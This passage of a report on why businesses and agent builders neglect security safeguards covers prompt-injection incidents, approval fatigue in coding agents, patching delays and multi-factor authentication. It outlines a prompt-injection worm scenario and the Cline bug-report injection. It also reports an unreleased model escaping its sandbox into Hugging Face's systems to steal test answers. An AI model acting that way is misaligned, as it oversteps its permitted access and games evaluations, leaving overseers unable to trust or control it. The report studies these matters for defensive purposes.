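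Publicity may have contributed to that last rise, but so may better products or pressure from banks and email providers. The national figures can't separate these causes, because almost every business in the country could have seen the same news. Separating them would require a comparison like the one between television markets, where some businesses heard much more about the attacks than others.

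Concern also might not turn into protection because people lack the skill or time to act on it. *DASP* (Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues, 2022) studied why software developers adopt security practices, using a general model of behaviour in which a person needs ability, opportunity and motivation to do something. A shop owner who hears a frightening story may be motivated to restrict a payment key, but she still needs to know how and have a free afternoon to do it.

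### Waiting for a famous disaster

Some people expect agent security to improve only after a widely known disaster. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) repeated his forecast of a "Challenger disaster", this time for coding agents and within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. Prompt injection would take over a programmer's agent, which would add the attack to any software packages the programmer could publish, infecting anyone who installed them.

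The flood studies partly support the idea that a disaster would help, since people do buy more protection after one, but they suggest that the effect would be modest and temporary. Among British businesses using or considering AI, 24% have practices for managing its security risks. If a famous attack had the same relative effect as a flood, that share would rise to about 26% among businesses that the attack hit and to just under 25% among those that only saw the news. Builders might react more strongly than homeowners, because many safeguards cost less than insurance, but nothing in the flood evidence suggests that most of them would change their behavior.

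The comparison with Challenger is also imperfect because nobody can stop all the agents that small businesses run. One organisation, NASA, ran the space shuttle, and after the 1986 explosion it stopped flights for more than two and a half years while engineers redesigned the part that had failed. Even NASA didn't retain the lesson. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that managers had again become used to a known fault because earlier flights had survived it.

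Frequent smaller incidents might do more than one disaster to keep builders cautious. In communities that flooded more than once, insurance purchases rose again after each flood. The board that had become more cautious was also reacting to a series of stories. Regular news about ordinary agent attacks could keep the danger in builders' minds, though they might also conclude that such attacks happen all the time and rarely hurt anyone they know.

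### The incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026, builders had real incidents to remember. One involved Cline, a coding tool whose makers used an AI automation to sort bug reports. Willison explains that an attacker could put a prompt injection in a report and use it to reach the keys for publishing new versions of the tool. Someone had privately warned Cline about the flaw, but the company didn't deal with it promptly. An attacker then published a version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers but did nothing worse.

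The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safety features turned off. The model broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The title of Willison's (2026) post about it, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, gives a fair idea of how vivid the incident was.

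Neither incident seems to have counted as the disaster people were waiting for. In August the security writer Daniel Miessler still described "the first big AI hack" as a future event. His *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* suggests that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and waiting until enough people have agents reading their mail. The scenario is plausible, but a prediction of a famous disaster is hard to test if people can decide after each incident that it wasn't big enough.

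It isn't known whether these incidents changed what builders do. The interviews in China and the UK survey came too early to show this, and the review of 157 agent projects didn't track how safeguards changed after an incident. A platform that hosts agents could find out by counting how many builders had a spending limit or a sandbox switched on in the weeks before and after the news from Hugging Face, and again a year later. Counts of article views or worried posts wouldn't be enough, since the publicity in Britain did little to change staff training.

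### Overreacting to vivid attacks

If availability explains why builders neglect attacks they can't picture, it should also make them overreact to attacks that are vivid but unlikely. The flood studies contain some evidence of this. Unflooded homeowners bought insurance after news that contained little information about their own risk, and Gallagher accepts that some of them may have bought too much. People also often bought too much in the online experiment on cyber insurance.

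The story from Hugging Face could have this effect on a builder. A model that escapes from a laboratory's test is easy to remember, but it has little to do with a lamp shop, whose agent is far more likely to obey a dishonest customer's email. An owner who reacts by switching to a model with a reputation for good behaviour, but leaves the payment key unrestricted, has addressed the wrong danger. She may also believe that she has dealt with security.

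The availability heuristic therefore predicts that builders will spend too much on defenses against attacks that make good stories and too little on defenses against quiet ones. It predicts low spending overall only if most attacks on agents are hard to picture. The copying of a customer list may be hard to picture, because nothing dramatic happens and often no victim knows about it. Fraudulent refunds are easier to picture because they resemble theft from a cash register, which any shopkeeper can imagine.

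Researchers could test this by asking builders which attacks on agents they remember, how likely they think each is, and which safeguards they have switched on. If availability matters, builders who remember an attack should be better protected against it than equally exposed builders who don't, even when the attack is rare. If builders can describe an attack in detail, think it likely and still leave the relevant safeguard off, the obstacle is something else, such as the time the safeguard takes.

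## The daily cost of safeguards

A builder can judge the risk of an attack about right and still leave a safeguard off, because using it takes effort every day and the only benefit is that an attack doesn't happen. Herley argued that rejecting security advice on these grounds is often rational. Researchers who study how people use security tools have collected evidence of this effort since the 1990s, first on passwords and later on software updates. AI agents have made the effort much easier to measure because they can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon.

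### Employees and their passwords

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, asked why employees broke password rules. They collected 139 answers to an online questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the true share may be higher because the other half left the question blank. Some employees blamed the rules, and one said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Others chose simple words or added a new number to an old password. Requiring regular changes was meant to limit the damage from stolen passwords, but these workarounds made passwords easier to steal.

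Many employees saw security as overhead that got in the way of their real work. Adams and Sasse also found that few understood how attackers crack passwords, and one manager thought hacking wasn't a problem because none of it was visible. But at the construction company, where threats were obvious, employees took exemplary care of their own passwords. People broke the rules to save effort, and doing so seemed harmless because they didn't understand the danger.

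In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) developed the point about effort into a general account. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the employee, and those the employee believed it would have for the company. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls. An employer should therefore save its demands for the rules that matter most.

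In her slides for a later talk, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse explains that the load adds up across tasks, and that how heavy it feels matters more than what a researcher would measure. The load includes delays and having to restart interrupted work. Her examples include 30 minutes a day spent logging in, and gadgets that jiggle the mouse to keep the screen from locking.

If this is right, whether the lamp shop's owner tolerates her agent's requests depends partly on how many codes her bank and email provider have already asked her for that day. But the evidence for a shared budget is thin. Seventeen interviews can show that people think about compliance this way, but not where the limit lies. *Case Study* (Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues, 2024), a project from Sasse's own research group, noted that researchers had widely studied the burden of single measures but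 not the combined effect of many.

### Programmers need usable tools too

Matthew Green and Matthew Smith argued in a 2016 article, *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, that most programmers who add encryption to a product know little about it, so the tools should be easy to use correctly and hard to misuse. Designers of encryption software had assumed that programmers were experts who could cope with difficult tools. H-BRS (2016), a German university's catalogue of design guidelines that cites the article, adds that most developers couldn't explain to a user what had gone wrong when a security function failed.

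Green and Smith offered an argument and a list of principles, and much advice of this kind is untested. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) traced the sources of recommendations for usable programming tools and found that less than a quarter were based on data. The share was even lower for security recommendations. One exception is *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), a controlled experiment with Python programmers. It found that simpler encryption tools helped, but that simplicity alone wasn't enough.

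The developers in China who wrote their own encryption would have had to find and learn a proper tool before it protected anything. A builder who runs an agent has to do the same kind of work once for each new safeguard, in addition to any daily work it requires.

### When the safeguard does the damage

For *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 graduate students at Michigan State University who used Windows 7 and had no technical background. Many of them disliked version 11 of iTunes, Apple's music player, because it removed the sidebar they used to find their music. One student could no longer manage her old iPod after an update and refused all iTunes updates from then on.

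Those updates also carried security fixes. One release before version 11 had fixed 163 flaws, most of them in the part of iTunes that displayed web pages. An attacker could exploit such a flaw by getting someone to click a link. None of the students mentioned security in connection with iTunes.

Java, which other programs rely on to run, annoyed the students even more. Four updates to fix serious security problems came out in six weeks just before the interviews. Because Java works in the background, the students noticed only the time its updates took.

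When an update appeared, the people Vaniea and colleagues interviewed could install it blindly, spend time researching it or refuse it. Refusing looked safest, since the program already worked. But one student who avoided most updates kept his antivirus software current, so he was willing to put up with updates when he could see what they protected. The interviews show that a bad update can put people off security fixes, but not how common this is, because the study relied on people's memories and didn't report how many refused later updates.

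A filter that holds back suspicious emails would give the lamp shop's owner similarly one-sided evidence. If the shop receives 50 emails a day and the filter wrongly holds one honest email in 250, it will make 73 mistakes a year, each of which keeps a customer waiting. At a 5% yearly chance of a harmful attack, she can expect one attack in 20 years, during which the filter would hold back about 1,460 honest emails.

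The filter could still be worth using. If each mistake takes her two minutes to fix and her time is worth $30 an hour, the mistakes cost her $73 a year. If the filter halves a 5% chance of losing $8,000, it saves her $200 a year on average. She notices the mistakes during her working week, but in most years there is no loss for the filter to prevent, so she doesn't see the savings.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

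Claude Code was originally designed to read files freely but ask before changing one or running most commands. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, warned in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that 15 relied on approvals during a task. They write that one programming job can trigger dozens of approval requests, though they didn't measure how users respond.

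Nearly all the available measurements come from Anthropic. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approve roughly 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads every one will still approve 97, so neither figure proves carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, but people can also reject a plan because they want a different result.

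Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid approval requests. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says many users set such broad rules for convenience. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent can do, and nothing later narrows it.

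Users also turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this change happens over roughly 750 sessions.

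Tiredness could explain this rise, and so could a record without incidents that makes the agent seem safer than it is. Experienced users may also have learned which tasks are safe to leave to the agent. They interrupt it more often than new users do, which suggests that they still supervise it in another way. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. But users can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, and the lamp shop's owner is packing lamps while the agent answers email.

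### Approving by reflex

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A user who has approved 99 harmless requests may approve the hundredth without reading it. The approval step then provides no protection, because the user would have approved a dangerous request too.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

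The fall from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce. Some of it could also occur because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the group that has already seen 50.

The 17% is more surprising, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before the session had had much time to wear them down. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or not cared because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

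A non-specialist builder may have more trouble understanding a request than paying attention to it. Anthropic writes that the average Claude Code user can read commands, but that a non-technical office worker shouldn't be expected to judge them. The lamp shop's owner could easily judge a request to refund $400 for a $60 lamp, but she could study a line of code for a minute without realising that it uploads her customer list.

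Approvals look even less worthwhile for her after accounting for lapses in attention. In the earlier example, two minutes of approvals a day cost $365 a year, against an expected loss of $160. If she caught attacks as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the approvals would save her about $22 of that $160.

### Fewer requests

A sandbox can replace many approvals, because the agent doesn't need to ask before acting within the sandbox's limits. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write files in its working folder and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

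If a user used to get 100 requests, one of them dangerous, she would now get about 16. If the dangerous action still requires her approval under the sandbox, about 1 in 16 requests is dangerous instead of 1 in 100, so each deserves more attention. The 84% figure measures the drop in requests, not whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

Anthropic calls a sandbox "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks can't run inside it at all. The lamp shop's agent does the same job every day, so the owner might spend an hour on setup and a few minutes whenever they add a service. Someone who gives a coding agent a different task each morning would have to adjust the sandbox far more often.

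### Putting off a cost one accepts

Some safeguards, such as a refund cap, only have to be set once, so daily effort is a poor explanation for why they are missing. If the owner agrees that a cap is worth the trouble and still hasn't set it, the reason may be present bias, the tendency to give immediate burdens and benefits more weight than later ones. This bias leads people to keep postponing tasks they mean to do.

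A simple economic model explains why a builder puts off setting up a safeguard. Let c be the effort of setting it up, s the expected loss from leaving it for another week, and β (a number between 0 and 1) the weight she gives to anything in the future. Setting up the safeguard today feels like a burden of c, and doing it next week feels like a burden of β(c + s), so she puts it off whenever β(c + s) is smaller than c.

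Suppose that restricting the payment key takes $10 worth of the owner's time and that each week's delay costs her $1 in expected losses. With β at 0.8, doing it next week feels like $8.80, so she waits. She plans to do it then, because waiting two weeks would feel like $9.60. But when next week comes, she faces the same choice and waits again. After a year, she has incurred $52 in expected losses to avoid a $10 job. Any β below about 0.91 has this effect, so she doesn't have to be unusually prone to delay.

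*Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations (2020)* notes that employees may wait until the last possible opportunity to comply with a security policy. That fits present bias, but an employee who bears little of the risk could have good reasons to wait. Some businesses told the UK government they might introduce AI security practices within a year. Their answers are just as hard to interpret, since some of the businesses may have been politely saying no.

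A platform could tell builders who procrastinate from those who think a safeguard isn't worth the time by letting them set their own deadline. The lamp shop's owner might choose a date after which her agent can't issue refunds until she has restricted the key. She has a reason to set that deadline if she knows she tends to put things off, but not if she thinks restricting the key isn't worth 20 minutes of her time.

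### Separating cost from misjudged risk

If cost is what stops builders from adding safeguards, lowering it should lead more of them to do so, even if their beliefs about the risk don't change. That increase wouldn't show that builders judge the risk well.

In the earlier example, the lamp shop's owner turned down a $200 package of safeguards because she thought it would save her $120 a year, when it would have saved her $300. If the price falls to $100, she will buy it without changing her mind about the risk. The $200 price deterred her only because she underestimated the risk.

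Researchers would therefore have to vary both effort and information. They could randomly assign builders to get a safeguard that takes a single click to set up, accurate figures on attacks, both, or neither. All the builders would estimate their own risk before and after. If the single click raises uptake and the figures don't, even among builders whose estimates were too low, effort is the better explanation. If the figures raise both estimates and uptake without easier setup, those builders had misjudged the risk.

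The second round of estimates matters because making a safeguard easier to use can also change builders' beliefs about the danger. A builder who sees a new button labelled "block prompt injection" may conclude that the platform considers the danger serious. The researchers should also recheck the agents' settings after a month or two and send each builder a harmless request that she ought to refuse. Otherwise they would count a builder who approves everything by reflex as protected.

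## Patching: how people respond to flaws they have been told about

A patch is an update that fixes a software flaw. Patches make a good test of why people go without protection, because the maker has announced the danger and the user usually only has to install the fix. If users still wait, ignorance explains less of their delay than it does of builders' failure to defend against prompt injection.

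Known exploited vulnerabilities, the flaws on a public list kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, give an even better test. CISA adds a flaw only if it has evidence that attackers are trying to use it and if a remedy exists (Edwards, 2024, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*). Readers of the list therefore know that the danger is real for somebody, though most have never knowingly suffered such an attack.

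### What Verizon's 26% counts

A yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before (*2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, 2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The patching data covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

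The 26% figure understates how often organisations acted, because it counts only flaws that were fully fixed. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a security vendor's article on the study, reports that 16% were left wholly unfixed, up from 12%, which leaves 58% partly fixed. Verizon apparently counts each flaw once per organisation, and counts it as fully fixed only when every affected machine has the patch. A company that patches 95 of its 100 vulnerable computers falls short. An attacker can still get in through the other five, but the company hasn't ignored the warning.

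Qualys, which sells software that scans computers for flaws, drew on over a billion of its records for *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The study counts each flaw on each machine separately and presents the results as a survival curve. Medical researchers use such curves to show what share of patients are alive at each point after a diagnosis. Here the curve shows what share of flaws are still unfixed. Average repair times leave out machines that nobody ever repairs, but a survival curve includes them. If a company patches half its computers in two days and never patches the rest, its average repair time is two days, but its curve drops to 50% and stays there.

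| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Of the four years Qualys studied, 2024 was the best, and 2025 was close to 2023. In 2022, 44.6% of cases were still open after 28 days. The fall from 38% to 26% is therefore a setback after a good year and doesn't show a long-term decline in patching.

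These organisations probably patch better than a small company. They pay Qualys to find their flaws, and its customers include most of the world's 100 largest companies. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it benefits from the conclusion that people can't keep up when they patch by hand.

In nearly all these cases a scanner had already found the flaw on the machine, so the organisation had a specific warning as well as a public one. But Qualys records when a flaw appeared in the scan results, and acknowledges that the machine's owner may not have seen them until later.

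### Flaws that attackers use and flaws they don't

If people neglect attacks because they seem hypothetical, we would expect them to fix a flaw sooner once attackers have used it on someone. Edwards compared flaws that had been used in attacks with flaws that had not, using data from Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' systems over the internet. The data covers more than a million organisations, including many that never bought a scanner, but it includes only flaws that are visible from the internet.

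Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix known exploited vulnerabilities and 621 days to fix other flaws. Much of that gap reflects severity, since nearly 60% of the exploited flaws were rated "critical", the highest level, compared with 30% of the others. But organisations still fixed exploited critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws. Among flaws rated "high", they fixed the exploited ones 1.8 times as fast, and among those rated "medium" there was almost no difference.

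The medium flaws suggest that organisations respond to proof of real attacks only when the flaw also looks serious. Edwards found that organisations fixed exploited flaws 2.5 times as fast when they were linked to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. This result fits availability, because ransomware is easy to picture and its victims always notice it, but it would also fit a sober estimate of the damage.

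Other differences could explain part of the gap. Every flaw on CISA's list has a remedy, while some unlisted flaws may have none. The typical listed flaw also turned up in 2.6 times as many organisations as the typical unlisted one, and widely used software may have better update tools.

Following the same flaw over time would avoid these problems, since researchers could check whether patching speeds up once attackers start to use it. But they would need to know when attacks began, and the date on CISA's list is a poor guide to that. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared the dates of the first evidence of a patch and the first evidence of exploitation for 366 flaws. The patch evidence came first for 307 of them, typically by about six months. For most of those 307, the only evidence of exploitation was that the flaw appeared on a list, so the attacks may have begun much earlier.

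CISA's public list of flaws gives a deadline for fixing each one, but only US federal agencies have to meet it. Edwards found that agencies met the deadline 63% more often than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, but the result suggests that many organisations could patch faster than they do when they are only warned.

The evidence partly supports the "unseen" explanation. People act sooner when attackers have already hit others, but the typical organisation still took almost six months to act. Edwards didn't separate organisations that had been attacked from those that hadn't, so the comparison can't show how much a person's own experience adds.

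### Before and after WannaCry

Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw on March 14, 2017. About a month later, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), code that showed how to exploit the flaw became public. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to spread by itself from one computer to the next. It infected more than 300,000 machines and caused over $4 billion in losses. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) notes that at least 45 British hospital groups couldn't use their computer systems and had to cancel appointments and surgery.

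The patch was as effective in April as in May, but in May everyone could see the harm. Dark Reading's *Speed of Windows 10 Adoption Not Affected by WannaCry* reports a survey by the software company 1E in which 86% of businesses said they took preventive measures after hearing about the attack, and 10% said it had infected them. At least 76% of those surveyed therefore acted without having been infected. As with flood insurance, people can evidently be moved to act by disasters that happened to others.

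The survey doesn't show how much these businesses did, or how many would have installed the patch in those weeks anyway. Scanner data is better evidence because it doesn't rely on what companies say about themselves. Qualys (2018), which tracked patching before and after WannaCry, reports that the effort organisations put into fixing a flaw depends on the risk attached to it.

The alarm may not have lasted. A year later, the security company Tanium surveyed 500 people at British organisations, and 36% said there had been panic straight after the attack but nothing had changed since. ITPro's *One year on from WannaCry* presents this as a sign that firms were still unprepared. But about two thirds of respondents did not report this pattern, and Tanium sells security products.

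Some of the delay before May was deliberate. In the 1E survey, 86% of businesses said they didn't send out patches as soon as they became available. A hospital has good reason to check that an update won't disable its scanners, but two months is a long time to spend checking a critical update.

### Too many flaws to fix

Verizon says the results for 2025 were poor because organisations had too much to do. The median organisation had 16 known exploited vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11 a year earlier. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes a presentation by Alex Pinto, the study's lead author: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

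A rough calculation supports Pinto. An organisation that fully fixed 38% of 11 flaws in 2024 and 26% of 16 flaws in 2025 would have fixed about four each year. The calculation is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage, but the result is what one would expect if a team can fix only a set number of flaws each year while the number of flaws keeps rising.

Qualys's count of individual machines fits the idea of a fixed output less well. The number of cases grew by 78% between 2024 and 2025, while the number that organisations closed grew by 68%, so they still fell behind. One explanation is that adding machines to an update takes little extra work, while each new flaw needs its own testing and approval.

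Qualys also argues that teams didn't slow down, because the median time to close a case stayed at nine days. But that median includes only closed cases, a problem that survival curves are meant to avoid. It could have stayed the same if teams kept fixing the easy machines in nine days and abandoned more of the difficult ones. The share of cases still open a week after a scanner found the flaw rose from 58% to 60%, so the early slowdown was small.

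Other companies read the figures differently. Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs* blames poor prioritisation, not a lack of capacity. In runZero's *Beyond Bugs* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a former head of a vulnerability response section at CISA, argues that nobody can patch everything, so organisations must choose. The two views are compatible, because prioritisation matters most when there isn't time for everything. A team that fixes dangerous flaws and leaves harmless ones open may be spending its time well, even if it patches a low percentage overall.

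Limited capacity also helps explain why exploited flaws get fixed sooner. Teams that can't fix every flaw may start with the ones they have proof were attacked. They might never fix the others, even if they consider them real.

The lamp shop's owner doesn't have thousands of computers, so the number of patches is a weaker excuse for her. But she has no IT department. Edwards found that smaller organisations were less likely to have exploited flaws but took longer to fix them. For a small business, capacity may mean having someone who knows that the server needs an update and how to install it.

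### OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant, is more like the lamp shop than any of these companies are. In February 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. It rated 63% of those it observed as vulnerable and said attackers could take over the host machine in 12,812 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. OpenClaw's makers had released an update with security fixes days earlier, on January 29.

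The interval was too short to show that non-specialists don't patch. At the large organisations in Qualys's data, about 60% of known exploited vulnerabilities were still open a week after a scanner found them, so a similar figure for OpenClaw wouldn't show that its users were slower than professionals. OpenClaw's users also had no scanner to tell them that their version was out of date.

The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so they may belong to far fewer than 40,214 people. The scan missed everyone who kept their control panel private. Those people had followed one piece of security advice and may have followed others, in which case 63% is too high for OpenClaw users as a whole.

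OpenClaw was also growing so fast that many installations were only days old. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, counted 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. If none of those had been updated and everyone who arrived later had installed the fixed version, about 54% of SecurityScorecard's 40,214 would have been vulnerable, less than the 63% it reported. Some newcomers may have installed old versions, SecurityScorecard may have included weaknesses that the update didn't fix, or the two companies may have counted differently.

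Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw was open to the internet by default. According to Censys, its default is to accept connections only from the machine it runs on. For people who want to reach it from elsewhere, OpenClaw's documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that keeps the control panel off the public internet. If Censys is right, the panels were exposed because someone changed the setting or used an installation method that changed it for them. When a hosting company's ready-made package opens the panel, a non-specialist may never learn that there was a safer setting.

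Censys found that most of the exposed panels it could reach still required a token, which works like a password. This may be why Brian Krebs found only hundreds of exposed panels in March. Requiring a token doesn't make an old version safe, though, because some flaws let an attacker get around it.

To learn whether owners patch, researchers would have to follow the same installations for several months and record each one's version. Repeating the count wouldn't be enough, because new users could raise the total even while existing users updated. Tracking versions would show whether owners updated soon after a release, after news of an attack, or never. Researchers would also need to separate owners who updated from those who switched the agent off.

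### What automatic updates change

Automatic updates remove most of the decisions that these studies measure, because users don't have to know about a flaw, believe in it or make time to fix it. In May 2017, the month of WannaCry, researchers published a serious flaw in the malware scanner built into Windows that an attacker could use without the user clicking on anything. According to Rapid7's *HaXmas Review A Year of Patch Tuesdays* (2017), the fix arrived with the scanner's regular updates, so most users should have received it quickly without taking any action.

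WannaCry is weaker evidence for automatic updates than it looks. Most of its victims used Windows 7, and Bitsight's *How the Impact of WannaCry Ransomware Was Felt Around the World* suggests that smoother automatic updates had protected more of the machines running Windows 10. But Microsoft found that WannaCry's attack code was designed to work only on Windows 7 and other older systems, so Windows 10 machines would mostly have escaped even without the patch.

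Automatic updates can also spread a mistake to everyone at once. *To Patch or Not to Patch* cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread outages. Other updates are malicious, like the LiteLLM backdoor.

Waiting a few days to install updates can avoid much of the danger from malicious ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an owner who takes 40 days to install each patch has a 2% yearly chance of losing $8,000 to an attack on a known flaw, and that this risk is proportional to the delay. Suppose also that installing every update immediately adds a 1% yearly chance of losing the same amount to a malicious update, and that waiting four days prevents nine in ten of those losses.

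| When the owner installs updates | Yearly loss from known flaws | Yearly loss from bad updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 days | $160 | almost $0 | about $160 |
| Immediately | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| After four days | $16 | $8 | $24 |

Waiting four days is the best choice here, but the right delay depends on the kind of update. A security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they may rush to exploit it during the wait. This supports Zheng and colleagues' advice to delay only releases that aren't security fixes. Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem first. If every organization waits four days and nobody inspects the new version in the meantime, they will all install any backdoor it contains.

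Even instant patching wouldn't stop some attacks. Qualys studied 52 prominent exploited flaws for which it had complete timelines, and attackers had used half of them before they were publicly disclosed. The 52 aren't a random sample, but when attackers use a flaw before it is disclosed, the patch comes too late for the first victims. Updates also don't restrict a payment key that has too many permissions or make an agent immune to prompt injection.

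## Multi-factor authentication: persuasion, defaults and requirements compared

In late 2025, 47% of British businesses required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for at least some of their networks or applications, up from 40% a year earlier, according to DSIT and the Home Office. The 2025 figure was 43% among businesses with fewer than ten employees and 90% among large ones. Part of the rise may only make up for a fall the year before. The survey also records whether a business has an MFA requirement, not how many of its logins use MFA, so a business that requires it only for its bookkeeping software can still answer yes.

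These figures are low for a safeguard that is usually free to switch on. Google has offered MFA to all its users since 2011, but *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 10% had turned it on by 2018. At the file-storage company Dropbox, it was fewer than 1% in 2016. Google's *The past, present and future of authentication* reports that more than 70% of regular users' accounts now have a second check. But this check appears only when a sign-in looks suspicious, and many of the people it covers never chose it, so the two percentages don't show that seven times as many people decided to use MFA.

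Companies have tried asking people to use MFA, switching it on for them, and shutting out anyone who refuses. Published results for each approach cover a very large number of accounts.

### Persuading Facebook users

Golla and colleagues tested messages on Facebook users in the United States who didn't have MFA. They ran four experiments, with an average of 622,419 people in each. In the first, 697,212 people saw one of nine prompts at the top of their news feed. Each prompt had a headline, a sentence of text and a "Turn On" button that started the setup.

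One headline was neutral ("Protect your account, pages, and friends"), one stressed the company's role ("Your security is our responsibility"), and one addressed the user ("You can increase your protection against account hacking"). The text underneath either repeated the benefits of MFA, said setup took just a few minutes, or explained that Facebook would ask for a code when it didn't recognise the device.

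Golla and colleagues didn't publish the click rate for each prompt, but combining the effects in their statistical model gives the odds of a click relative to the plainest prompt:

| Headline | Text on benefits | Text on setup time | Text on how MFA works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Company's responsibility | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| User's own protection | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.70 |

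Only about 1% of people clicked on the plainest prompt, and about 1.7% clicked on the best one. Neither the headline about the company's responsibility nor the promise of a quick setup had a statistically significant effect.

The reason the best prompt worked is less clear. Golla and colleagues credit its appeal to personal responsibility, but its headline was also the only one that mentioned hacking. The explanation of how MFA works may have helped because it told people they wouldn't need a code at every login. If so, the daily effort had been putting some people off, and the message about setup time didn't address it.

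Three more experiments changed the design of the prompt. Adding the user's first name raised clicks by 26%, covering the whole news feed raised them by 22%, and putting a grey "Not Now" button next to the blue "Turn On" button raised them by 11%. Click rates were very low, though. The published test result implies that adding the first name raised clicks from about 11 to about 14 per 1,000 people. The news feed result needs checking, because its test statistic is more than a hundred times as large as a 22% rise on so few clicks would produce.

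Clicking only started the setup. The designs that raised clicks also raised the number of people who ended up with MFA, but Golla and colleagues don't give the share who finished. Of those who turned it on, 95.2% still had it 90 days later. Daily use therefore doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle for people willing to start, at least on a site that asks for a code only on unfamiliar devices.

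Each prompt was a single request. A platform could ask again, but Golla and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing similar prompts if they see them repeatedly. Even if each of ten prompts persuaded 1.7% of the remaining users, about 84% of users would still be without MFA.

### Switching it on for people

In 2021, Google began turning on MFA for users instead of waiting for them to do it themselves. That October, Mardini and Kim (2021) announced in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* that Google would turn on MFA for another 150 million accounts by the end of December. Google would also require it for 2 million YouTube creators. The following February, Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had done both and that the number of compromised accounts "among those users" had fallen by 50%.

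Kim doesn't say what Google compared the enrolled accounts with. The wording suggests that Google compared the same accounts before and after the change, though it could have used accounts it hadn't enrolled. Google didn't respond to a reporter's request for details, according to TechTarget's *Google: 2-step verification led to 50% fewer account hacks*.

Comparing the same accounts before and after MFA would confuse its effect with the effects of anything else that changed in those months. Suppose that break-ins fell by 20% on all Google accounts because criminals had moved on to other targets. Of every 100 earlier break-ins, 20 would have disappeared anyway, and MFA would have prevented 30 of the remaining 80, or 38%. A large theft of passwords just before the change would also have exaggerated MFA's effect, by making break-ins unusually common in the earlier period.

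Comparing the enrolled accounts with accounts that Google hadn't enrolled would have a different problem, because the two groups may already have differed in how secure they were. Google chose accounts with "proper backup mechanisms", such as a phone that could receive a code, so that their owners could still get in. People who have given Google a phone number may also have better passwords or check their accounts more often.

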